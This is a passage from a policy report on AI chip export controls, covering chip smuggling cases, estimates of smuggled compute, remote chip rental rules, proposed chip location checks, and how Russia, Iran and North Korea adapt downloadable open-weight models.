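Chip controls may not have helped either. Nvidia designed the A800 with slower links between chips so that it could sell it to China under the October 2022 limits, according to InternetUA's *Китайський супутниковий ШІ навчали на чипах Nvidia* (2026). The United States extended the limits to cover the A800 in October 2023, and Nvidia stopped deliveries that year. The United States sanctioned Chang Guang only that December, for allegedly supplying images to Russia's Wagner mercenaries. If Chang Guang bought its chips before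 October, an ordinary licensing check would have found no ban on either the chips or the company.

It is still unknown when Chang Guang got the chips. Nvidia says it supplied its Chinese customers in line with the rules. A catch-all control depends on knowing who ends up using the chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that the company had no system for knowing this.

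The 2022 limit was also poorly suited to this kind of model. Slower links do the most harm when thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, as they do in training a large language model. A job that uses 16 chips slows down much less. Even if the A800 had been banned completely, Chang Guang could probably have used older or Chinese chips and waited longer.

The United States had more influence over American satellite images. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) reports that officials quietly urged companies to limit public access but did not order them to. The Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* reports that Planet Labs delayed its images by 96 hours, then by 14 days, and later restricted distribution further. A two-week delay makes an image nearly useless for finding a parked aircraft but hardly matters for a radar station. Chinese companies kept publishing,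 and one made its Middle East imagery free to subscribers. Bill Greer, who runs a nonprofit satellite service, complained that Iran was still getting its data while the public was losing access.

The US sanctions of May 2026 came after the damage was done, and Chang Guang had already been under US sanctions for more than two years. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* (2026) predicted that the new sanctions would have little effect and noted that Chang Guang and MizarVision publicly carried on as before. One of the three Chinese companies used the sanctions in a recruitment advertisement, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. The United States did not sanction Emposat, although the satellite depends on Emposat's stations.

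China had the clearest power to act. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space, and the satellite's maker, seller and ground operator are all Chinese, as is MizarVision. The only other governments with direct power over the service are those that host Emposat's stations abroad. They could refuse to let the company serve Iran, much as Panama and Liberia can let the US Navy search ships that fly their flags. The Guards would then lose some contact time with the satellite, but the stations in China could still serve them.

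## Smuggled and rented AI chips

Chang Guang trained its image model on only 16 chips and may have bought them lawfully. Companies that train large language models need thousands of chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. Some Chinese buyers get them from smugglers, while others rent time over the internet on chips in countries where they are legal.

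### How the US rules changed

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls, which required a licence for chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. A year later BIS dropped the link test, so the rules also covered the A800 and H800, slower-linked chips that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had made for China. Nvidia then brought out the weaker H20. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, which describes this sequence, predicted that the next round of rules, due in May 2025, would probably fail too. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them.

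| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips with fast links |
| October 2023 | Link test dropped; the A800 and H800 now need licences |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide licence tiers |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction; China then restricts H20 imports |
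| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips rented to Chinese companies; Diffusion Rule formally ends |

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms. The rule limits a chip's total processing performance (TPP) to 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Shipments to China may not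 exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the US must test each batch.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judges these terms difficult to audit once the chips are in China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Meanwhile, in Congress, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed several stricter chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

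### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

The largest smuggling case concerns servers built by Super Micro, a California company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* calls it only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Gerut (2026) identifies it and notes that it had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran. In March 2026, prosecutors charged an outside broker, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder.

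According to the indictment, Liaw and the manager had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, then on to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China in about three weeks of April and May 2025. They don't give a total for the whole scheme, so $2.5 billion is an upper limit on what reached China.

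The group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Super Micro's auditors, then reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors came, surveillance cameras filmed the broker and a colleague softening the glue on serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving the stickers onto the replicas. The Justice Department has not said what first raised suspicion. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the charges became public.

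On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao. They allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and used his own firms to hide who was ordering them. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial and that the Justice Department regards Shao and the Taiwan manager as fugitives.

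A case in Florida involved far fewer chips and a simpler disguise. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses two Americans and two Chinese nationals of using a Tampa firm called Janford Realtor, which did no real estate business, to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They exported 400 A100s, a model from 2020, between October 2024 and January 2025, and received nearly $3.9 million from China. Investigators found the scheme while it was still running and stopped two more shipments, of newer chips.

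The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian supplier and send them through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, for *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the buyers had failed its checks and received nothing from Nvidia. A seller's checks can stop an unfamiliar customer, but they are much weaker when a board member helps the customer pass, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro. Arrests have continued, including one in California reported in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

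### How many chips reached China

The fullest estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 model) that would give the same computing power. The 400 old chips from Florida amount to only 126 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then divided by the share of smuggling it thinks comes to light, about a quarter. If 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 520,000. Epoch's median estimate was 530,000. Nobody knows the detection rate, and the total varies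 eightfold across Epoch's range of 10 to 80 percent.

The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. The researchers multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of yearly sales, and allowed for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate was 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
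|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's combined figure is about a third of China's AI compute. Its other numbers imply that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents lawfully or from its own factories, so the smuggled share could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had a lower median estimate for 2024 alone of 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Much of the difference comes from 2025, when smugglers moved to the faster Blackwell chips.

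These estimates are less independent than they look. All three draw on the same CNAS model of Chinese sellers, and some of the same chips probably appear in both halves of Epoch AI's work. In the first half, two entries, Super Micro's buyer and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the Nvidia processors the company imported, at least 136,000, and the equipment Nvidia found when it inventoried the company's sites, equal to about 86,000. Epoch AI treated the two companies as separate in April, but the December indictment has since tied Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, so some chips may be counted twice.

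### What C4ADS found in the records

In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a study based on documents rather than a model. Its researchers searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and mapped three pathways.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually inside larger contracts and through resellers with no Nvidia licence. Trade data show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The last pathway is ownership of the companies that import chips. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

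C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples of the university purchases. An institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised distributor. Minzu University, which serves ethnic minorities, bought a facial-recognition server for "smart" classrooms. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

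The chips and shipments on the first two pathways total about $15 million, while the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months of 2025. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Purchase records can also overstate smuggling, since a reseller in 2025 could be selling an A100 or A800 that entered China lawfully before the ban on that model.

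Other record searches show the same pattern. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group better known for tracking Russian mercenaries, found six shipments worth $642,060 that passed through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, searched more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchase records and found 374 companies involved in the trade, some of them shell companies.

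### Chips in Russia, Iran and North Korea

The best-documented shipments to Russia came through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, had sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers between April and August that year, worth about $300 million. Many of them contained Nvidia's H100 or similar chips. If every server held the usual eight, Russia received almost 9,000 chips, enough to train the 70-billion-weight model described earlier in about three weeks. India has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so the sale may not have broken Indian law. Trade records show the servers left India, but not who uses them now.

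There is much less evidence about Iran and North Korea. The prosecutions, the C4ADS study and the smuggling estimates all concern shipments to China, so they are little help in judging whether chips reach either country. Both already get electronics through traders in China and Hong Kong, and the Chinese market that openly sells restricted chips would be an obvious source for those traders. A few dozen chips would be hard to notice among hundreds of thousands. The US government takes the risk seriously enough to require anyone applying to sell H200s to China to list any customers in Iran, North Korea or Russia who would use the chips remotely.

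Price may limit this trade more than policing does. One Chinese smuggler in Epoch AI's table sold about 2,000 chips at twice the manufacturer's price, and an Iranian buyer would presumably pay even more. But Iran could afford nearly $37 million for a satellite, and that sum would have bought several hundred chips even at such prices.

### Renting chips in another country

A company in Shanghai can train a model in Malaysia without importing anything. Its engineers log in, upload the training data, run the job and download the weights, so there is no cargo to search. The 15 trillion tokens of text in the earlier example take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and the finished model is far smaller.

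Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent AI chips in data centres abroad, provided that the customer was not on a sanctions list and the use was not forbidden. BIS had tried to stop Chinese companies from owning such data centres. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, explains that the licence requirement applies wherever a company with a Chinese parent takes delivery of the chips. Renting from a Malaysian company avoided this requirement because the Malaysian company owned the chips.

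The export controls had other large gaps. Asia Times describes an American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker that freely exported Nvidia's best chips because the blacklist did not cover it. Chinese companies in Southeast Asia were using top Nvidia servers.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule will stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. A seller now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million,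 about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep doing so. BIS also now requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

A customer just under the threshold could still train the 70-billion-weight model in seven or eight months. It could also split the work among unrelated providers, though this would slow the training. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which prevents the easiest way of splitting it. Enforcement depends on the owner knowing who the customer's parent company is, and Megaspeed's ownership puzzled reporters and investigators for more than a year.

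Rented chips do have an advantage for the government controlling exports. As with Iran's Chinese satellite, the provider can cut the customer off at any time. The customer then has no hardware to resell, though it keeps any weights it has already downloaded.

### Can governments control chips like uranium?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should guard advanced chips as they guard fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks runs an AI safety research centre, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that computing power limits a dangerous AI system much as fissile material limits a bomb, and that chips and fissile material are both hard to make. They therefore want states to license chip sales, track each chip's location,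 inspect the sites, and have manufacturers build in features that reveal or disable a chip in the wrong place.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in 2025 a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that 1968 treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield's version would allow a state to import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for the most powerful AI. Belfield, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others argued in a 2024 paper that chips are a good means of regulating AI because outsiders can detect large quantities of them, sellers can exclude buyers, anyone can count them, and few companies make them.

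The small number of makers is the strongest part of the comparison. The Condor II controls worked even though missile technology had more suppliers than AI chips do. About a dozen countries can enrich uranium, but one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, cites an estimate that American companies will produce computing power equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker.

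International inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a bomb, and a car could carry it. The 6,000 chips that train the 70-billion-weight model in a month would fill 750 servers, weighing nearly 100 tonnes and drawing more than 7 megawatts. But a smuggler can send the chips one crate at a time, and a single crate is already useful, as Chang Guang's model shows, while a few hundred grams of uranium has no military use.

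The comparison is weakest on resale. Weapon-grade uranium has no open market, and offering it for sale is a crime almost everywhere. Thousands of lawful companies want AI chips, so a middleman's order looks like any other, and a Chinese reseller breaks no Chinese law. Similarly, the small processors that Russia puts in its drones are sold in ordinary shops.

AI chips become outdated quickly, which helps export controls. A stolen stock of uranium-235 is a permanent problem because its half-life is about 700 million years, while an A100 from 2020 did less than a third of the work of an H100 from 2022. A smuggler therefore has to keep buying chips to keep up, and each purchase is another chance to get caught. But old chips can still run useful models, and a state with modest aims may not care that they are slow.

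Chips are harder to detect than uranium, which gives off weak radiation. Inspectors in Libya also learned a good deal from stray particles on second-hand equipment. A boxed chip gives off no radiation, and a 7-megawatt data center looks like a factory. Customs officers and auditors have to rely on serial numbers and paperwork, and the smugglers used the hair dryer to get around those checks.

These properties suggest that governments could keep a state from secretly assembling hundreds of thousands of chips, but would struggle to keep it from getting a few thousand. Nuclear controls have to work for quantities as small as a few kilograms of material. Chip controls can't currently work for similarly small quantities, and a sanctioned state may only want a few hundred chips, so the comparison with nuclear controls is most useful for China and least useful for Iran or North Korea.

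### Location checks

Unlike uranium, an AI chip can help verify its own location. In a location check, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the computer. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a computer in Malaysia. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion also delays signals. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

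Such a check would have exposed the dummy servers, which had no keys to sign with. It would not help with rented chips, because they are where they should be. If an owner disconnected a chip from the internet, the only sign would be the lack of an answer, and somebody would then have to go and look.

The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that Congress may attach to the defence budget, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

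The bill may also be weaker than its supporters suggest. If the Commerce Department agrees, sellers could comply through inspections or company statements instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a self-described amateur, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner with notice can move or replace the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors value surprise. The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case prepared for two visits and were caught partly because of a camera.

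### What the controls have achieved

The controls have restricted supply enough that smugglers in Epoch AI's table resold chips for 28 to 106 percent more than the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI also found signs that black-market demand fell when the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, as one would expect if buyers had used smugglers only because they had to.

The controls have also limited the scale of smuggling. Even 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were only about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, roughly as many as one American developer, xAI, owned. If gathered in one place, they could still train more than a hundred models of 70 billion weights in a month. But smuggled chips come in scattered lots, which are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones.

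It is harder to establish that the controls delayed China's chipmaking. Feith reports that Huawei's latest chip still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. China was behind in chipmaking before the controls, so they cannot explain the whole four-year gap. The limits on chipmaking machinery have probably widened it, since Huawei's small output suggests that its suppliers struggle to make advanced chips in quantity.

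The controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, though the effort began earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates the national plan for semiconductors to 2014. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated this effort but have made limited progress in holding back China's AI and advanced chips. The claim of limited progress is hard to reconcile with Huawei's low output, unless one expected the controls to stop Chinese AI altogether. Beijing also restricts American chips. It limited H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again, and it can require buyers to purchase Chinese chips as a condition of buying American ones.

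A successful Chinese chip industry could also supply Russia, Iran and North Korea. These countries now depend on diverted American-designed chips, whose maker has at least some duty to ask where they go, while Huawei would have much less reason to ask. For now, Huawei makes so few advanced chips that it probably has little to spare for these countries, and Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips would be served first.

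## Downloadable models and the skill to adapt them

A state that wants to use AI rather than develop it can avoid most of the chip trade. The developer of an open-weight model has already done the computing needed to train it, and anyone can download the result. Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models and data. An engineer in Moscow or Tehran needs only an internet connection and a disk to get one, with no broker, shipping company or customs office involved. If a site blocks visitors from one country, someone elsewhere can copy the file and pass it on.

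Chinese companies supply much of the AI model supply that Russia downloads, but American and French companies publish weights too. Bondar lists Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek among those that Russian developers adapt for government and military use.

### One server to run a model, hundreds to train it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download in about 11 hours. To answer quickly, the model needs its weights in the chips' own memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights need at least seven of these chips. Seven would leave 60 gigabytes for the text the model is processing, which could serve a small team but not a whole ministry. The owner would probably use a standard server with eight.

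Training such a model takes far more. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights and use only a few of them for each token. The chips must hold all the weights in memory, but the arithmetic depends on the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has 284 billion weights and uses about 13 billion per token. In the same proportion, a trillion-weight model would use about 46 billion.

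A recent Russian model is a useful guide to the amount of training text. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, trained it on 17.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). By the formula given earlier, training the trillion-weight model on that much text would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4,600 chips from 2023, in 575 servers, running for a month. If the model used all its weights for every token, training would take more than twenty times as many operations. Anyone who downloads the trained model avoids this computation entirely.

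### Russian models built on Qwen

Two of Russia's best-known AI developers, Yandex and the online bank T-Bank, built models on Alibaba's Qwen. The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro 1.0 | T-Bank | Qwen 2.5 | About 142 billion tokens |
| T-pro 2.0 (July 2025) | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | 40 billion tokens, then fine-tuning |
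| Alice AI LLM (October 2025) | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | Several trillion tokens |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (November 2026) | Yandex | None, trained from scratch | 17.5 trillion tokens |

T-Bank turned Qwen3 into a Russian product about three months after Alibaba released it in April 2025. Its engineers had already done the same kind of retraining on an older Qwen model, according to *T-pro-it-1.0*, the published description of their first model.

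The bank spent about 120 million roubles, or roughly $1.5 million, on the new model, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025). The main training stage needed little computing power. By the earlier formula, one server with eight chips could have done the computation in about four weeks, not counting trial runs or data preparation.

*T-pro 2.0* (2025), T-Bank's technical paper, compares the bank's model with the Qwen model it was adapted from. On MERA, a Russian test of general knowledge and logic, T-pro scored 0.66 and Qwen 0.58. On a Russian version of a hard mathematics competition, T-pro scored 0.704 and Qwen 0.706. T-Bank had improved the model's Russian, but most of its mathematical ability came from Qwen.

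Yandex went further with its 2026 model and trained it starting from random weights. The model has 80 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token, so training it would have taken roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, or about 300 chips for a month. Yandex surely needed more chips for experiments and lost time, but even 1,500 would be a modest share of the nearly 9,000 that may have reached Russia through India. Adapting the big Qwen model had probably taken at least as much computing, because it uses about 22 billion weights per token.

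In Yandex's own tests, the new model beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a larger Nvidia model on factual questions in Russian. It also solved 88.7 percent of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems at least once in eight attempts, a higher share than two open models of comparable size. Yandex still relied on published Chinese research. The model's main memory mechanism came from the developer of Kimi, and its method of choosing experts came from DeepSeek. Yandex released the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so engineers in Pyongyang can download it as easily as they can download Chinese models.

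GigaChat, the other large Russian model family, comes from the state-controlled bank Sber. According to *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the page for an open-weight version with 430 billion parameters, the model nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2 at fixing bugs in real software (42.6 percent against 44.8 percent) but solved less than half as many command-line tasks. DeepSeek has since released a newer generation of models.

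In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for Carnegie, the economist Kiselev (2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, mostly for the state. He attributes Russia's lag to weak property rights and courts, and says war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened it. Yandex's results, which appeared four months later, do not refute him, because they do not put Russia near the American or Chinese frontier. They do show that Russia has a team that can train a good mid-sized model.

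### Who uses the models in Russia

Most of the documented use is civilian. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models handled 54 percent of the tokens that business customers processed on its cloud platform, Qwen 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5 percent. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold in a year. Customers found them cheaper than Western ones and easier to pay for, since sanctions keep many Western companies out of Russia. Yandex's share probably overstates Russian independence, because one of its own models was developed from Qwen.

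Optimistic official statements show the same confusion. The AI Alliance, an association of Russian AI companies, describes its members' language models as a "sovereign stack" that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and cites T-Bank's T-Pro as evidence. The alliance expects China to regulate access to Chinese models more closely but not to cut Russia off.

Military use of downloadable models is easier to document for images than for text. Ukrainian examiners found that the V2U attack drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. The drone reportedly ran a further-trained version of YOLOv5, an object-detection network that anyone can download. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, reports that the Russian military rates its image and audio processing at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical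 readiness, meaning nearly ready or already proven, and its language processing at 1 to 3, the level of early research.

Bondar reports that the military runs its versions of foreign language models on closed, local computers, but she also found that the armed forces had no certified language tool in operation. Part of her evidence is job advertisements, which show what civilian companies use. More than a third of AI vacancies mentioned a technique in which a program searches an organisation's documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model. She expects the army to adopt the same tools, mostly through civilian engineers working informally. Her forecast is plausible because commanders spend over 55 percent of their planning time on paperwork.

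A firmer example comes from Russian military intelligence, whose hacking unit APT28 used a Qwen coding model to generate commands for malware during an attack, according to KCSI's *If You Can't Beat Them, Steal*. The malware sent requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, presumably because a 32-billion-weight model is far too big to hide on a victim's machine. Using a hosted copy was more convenient for the hackers than running the model on their own computers, but it also meant that an American company could see and block the requests.

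The Kremlin considers its armed forces' dependence on foreign AI unacceptable but unavoidable in the short term, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. The Kremlin nevertheless plans to use AI in areas from air defence to nuclear forces under its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036.

### Iran's national platform

Iran's government has built a national AI platform out of open-source technology. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, described the approach as using and localising successful global models, according to CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, an Iranian government announcement. The platform runs on graphics processors and offers language models, models that handle both images and text, and tools for building applications. Sharif University of Technology, which several governments have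 sanctioned, helped build it.

Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the institute in charge, said the platform does not use any foreign service. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* quotes him telling reporters, "If the internet is cut off, nothing will happen to the platform." If that is true, the model weights must be on Iranian servers. Together with Afshin's remark, this suggests that Iranian engineers adapted downloaded models, though neither man named the models in these remarks. Rabiei has also spoken of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, according to CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*, but a platform assembled from other developers' models is far from that goal.

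The platform's stated users are companies and researchers. The evidence for military use of AI in Iran is mainly claims. Iranian officials advertise AI in drones, missiles and intelligence work, according to the security company Recorded Future (2026), but it found better evidence that Iranian hackers use language models for deceptive emails and online influence campaigns. Iran's long internet blackouts in 2026 also left large gaps in what outsiders could observe. Iran's police use facial recognition to find women without headscarves, so the state can put AI to use when it has cameras and an identity database to connect it to.

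### North Korea

The best evidence of North Korean AI use concerns making money. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes IT workers who use generative AI to write false CVs, make profile photos, and change their faces and voices during video interviews. North Korean hackers use language models to write malicious code and convincing emails. They stole a record $2.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 60 percent of the sector's losses worldwide, but no one can say how much of that sum was due to AI.

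Neither task requires North Korea to run a model at home, because its workers abroad can use commercial services under false names. The Insider also says that North Korean engineers use older or grey-market Nvidia and Qualcomm chips and adapt heavy software to run on them, but it gives no examples. The claim is plausible, since a model with 32 billion weights can run on one H100, and rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces the memory they need to about 16 gigabytes. No comparable evidence links a downloaded model to a North Korean weapon.

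### What fine-tuning takes

Running a downloaded model is fairly simple, but making it useful for a new purpose takes suitable data, a training method, tests that catch the model's mistakes, and a way to fit it into equipment or an office routine.

T-Bank published most of this recipe. Its engineers first replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in Qwen's vocabulary with pieces of Cyrillic words, so that the model could process Russian in fewer tokens. They then trained it on 40 billion tokens of questions and answers. For fine-tuning, they collected about 14 million instructions from public sources and filtered them down to 468,000, balanced across six subject areas and three levels of difficulty. A larger Qwen or DeepSeek model wrote eight answers to each instruction, and a grading model that T-Bank had trained helped choose among them. Finally, the new model wrote 16 answers to each of 100,000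 instructions, and further training pushed it towards its best answer and away from its worst.

T-Bank also released the weights, the fine-tuning data and a mathematics test. A foreign team could repeat much of the work or just use the model. T-Bank's demonstration version ran on a single H100 and served around 20 people at a time.

A published method for adapting a model does not guarantee a good result. *Ruadapt* (Tihomirov and Chernyshev, 2025), a paper from Moscow State University, presents a cheaper method of adapting models to Russian, which also replaces the vocabulary. The Ruadapt version of Qwen3-32B that T-Bank tested scored below the unmodified Qwen on all the tests of knowledge, dialogue and reasoning. T-Bank was testing a competitor, so its choice of tests and settings may have favoured its own model. Still, the result fits a known risk, described in *Ruadapt* itself, that retraining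 can make a model lose abilities it had before.

Yandex's report describes the kind of problem engineers meet in practice. Its team used small experiments to predict the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a larger trial run at that rate, the error jumped and some of the numbers inside the network grew out of control, a fault none of the smaller models had shown. Changing how the network chose its experts did not fix it, and capping the large numbers made the model worse. Another remedy worked but slowed training by about 5 percent. The engineers finally added a small penalty for large outputs, which solved the problem with no visible drawback.

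A team new to this fault might have blamed its data or chips. Yandex has now published the fix, so the next team can read about it in an afternoon. AI developers publish this kind of experience far more often than missile or centrifuge engineers did, which is one reason to expect the skill to spread faster. But they don't publish all of it. When Yandex looked for a formula to predict the learning rate, it found an explicit one in only one of the public reports it reviewed, and its own estimate was more than twice as high.

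In Yandex's case, data mattered more than method. The company trained four versions of a model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one improvement at a time. The average score rose from 63.0 to 67.0 with better data, to 68.6 with the new network design, and to 69.1 with tuned settings, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from the data.

The data needed to train AI for weapons is not on the internet. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that limits on computing power or on the release of weights miss small, specialised military models, because AI systems differ mainly in the data they learn from. The V2U supports their argument, since its network is small and public, and only later training adapted it for use in a weapon. They proposed controls on data, which might protect personal information that companies collect but cannot restrict what an army films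 for itself.

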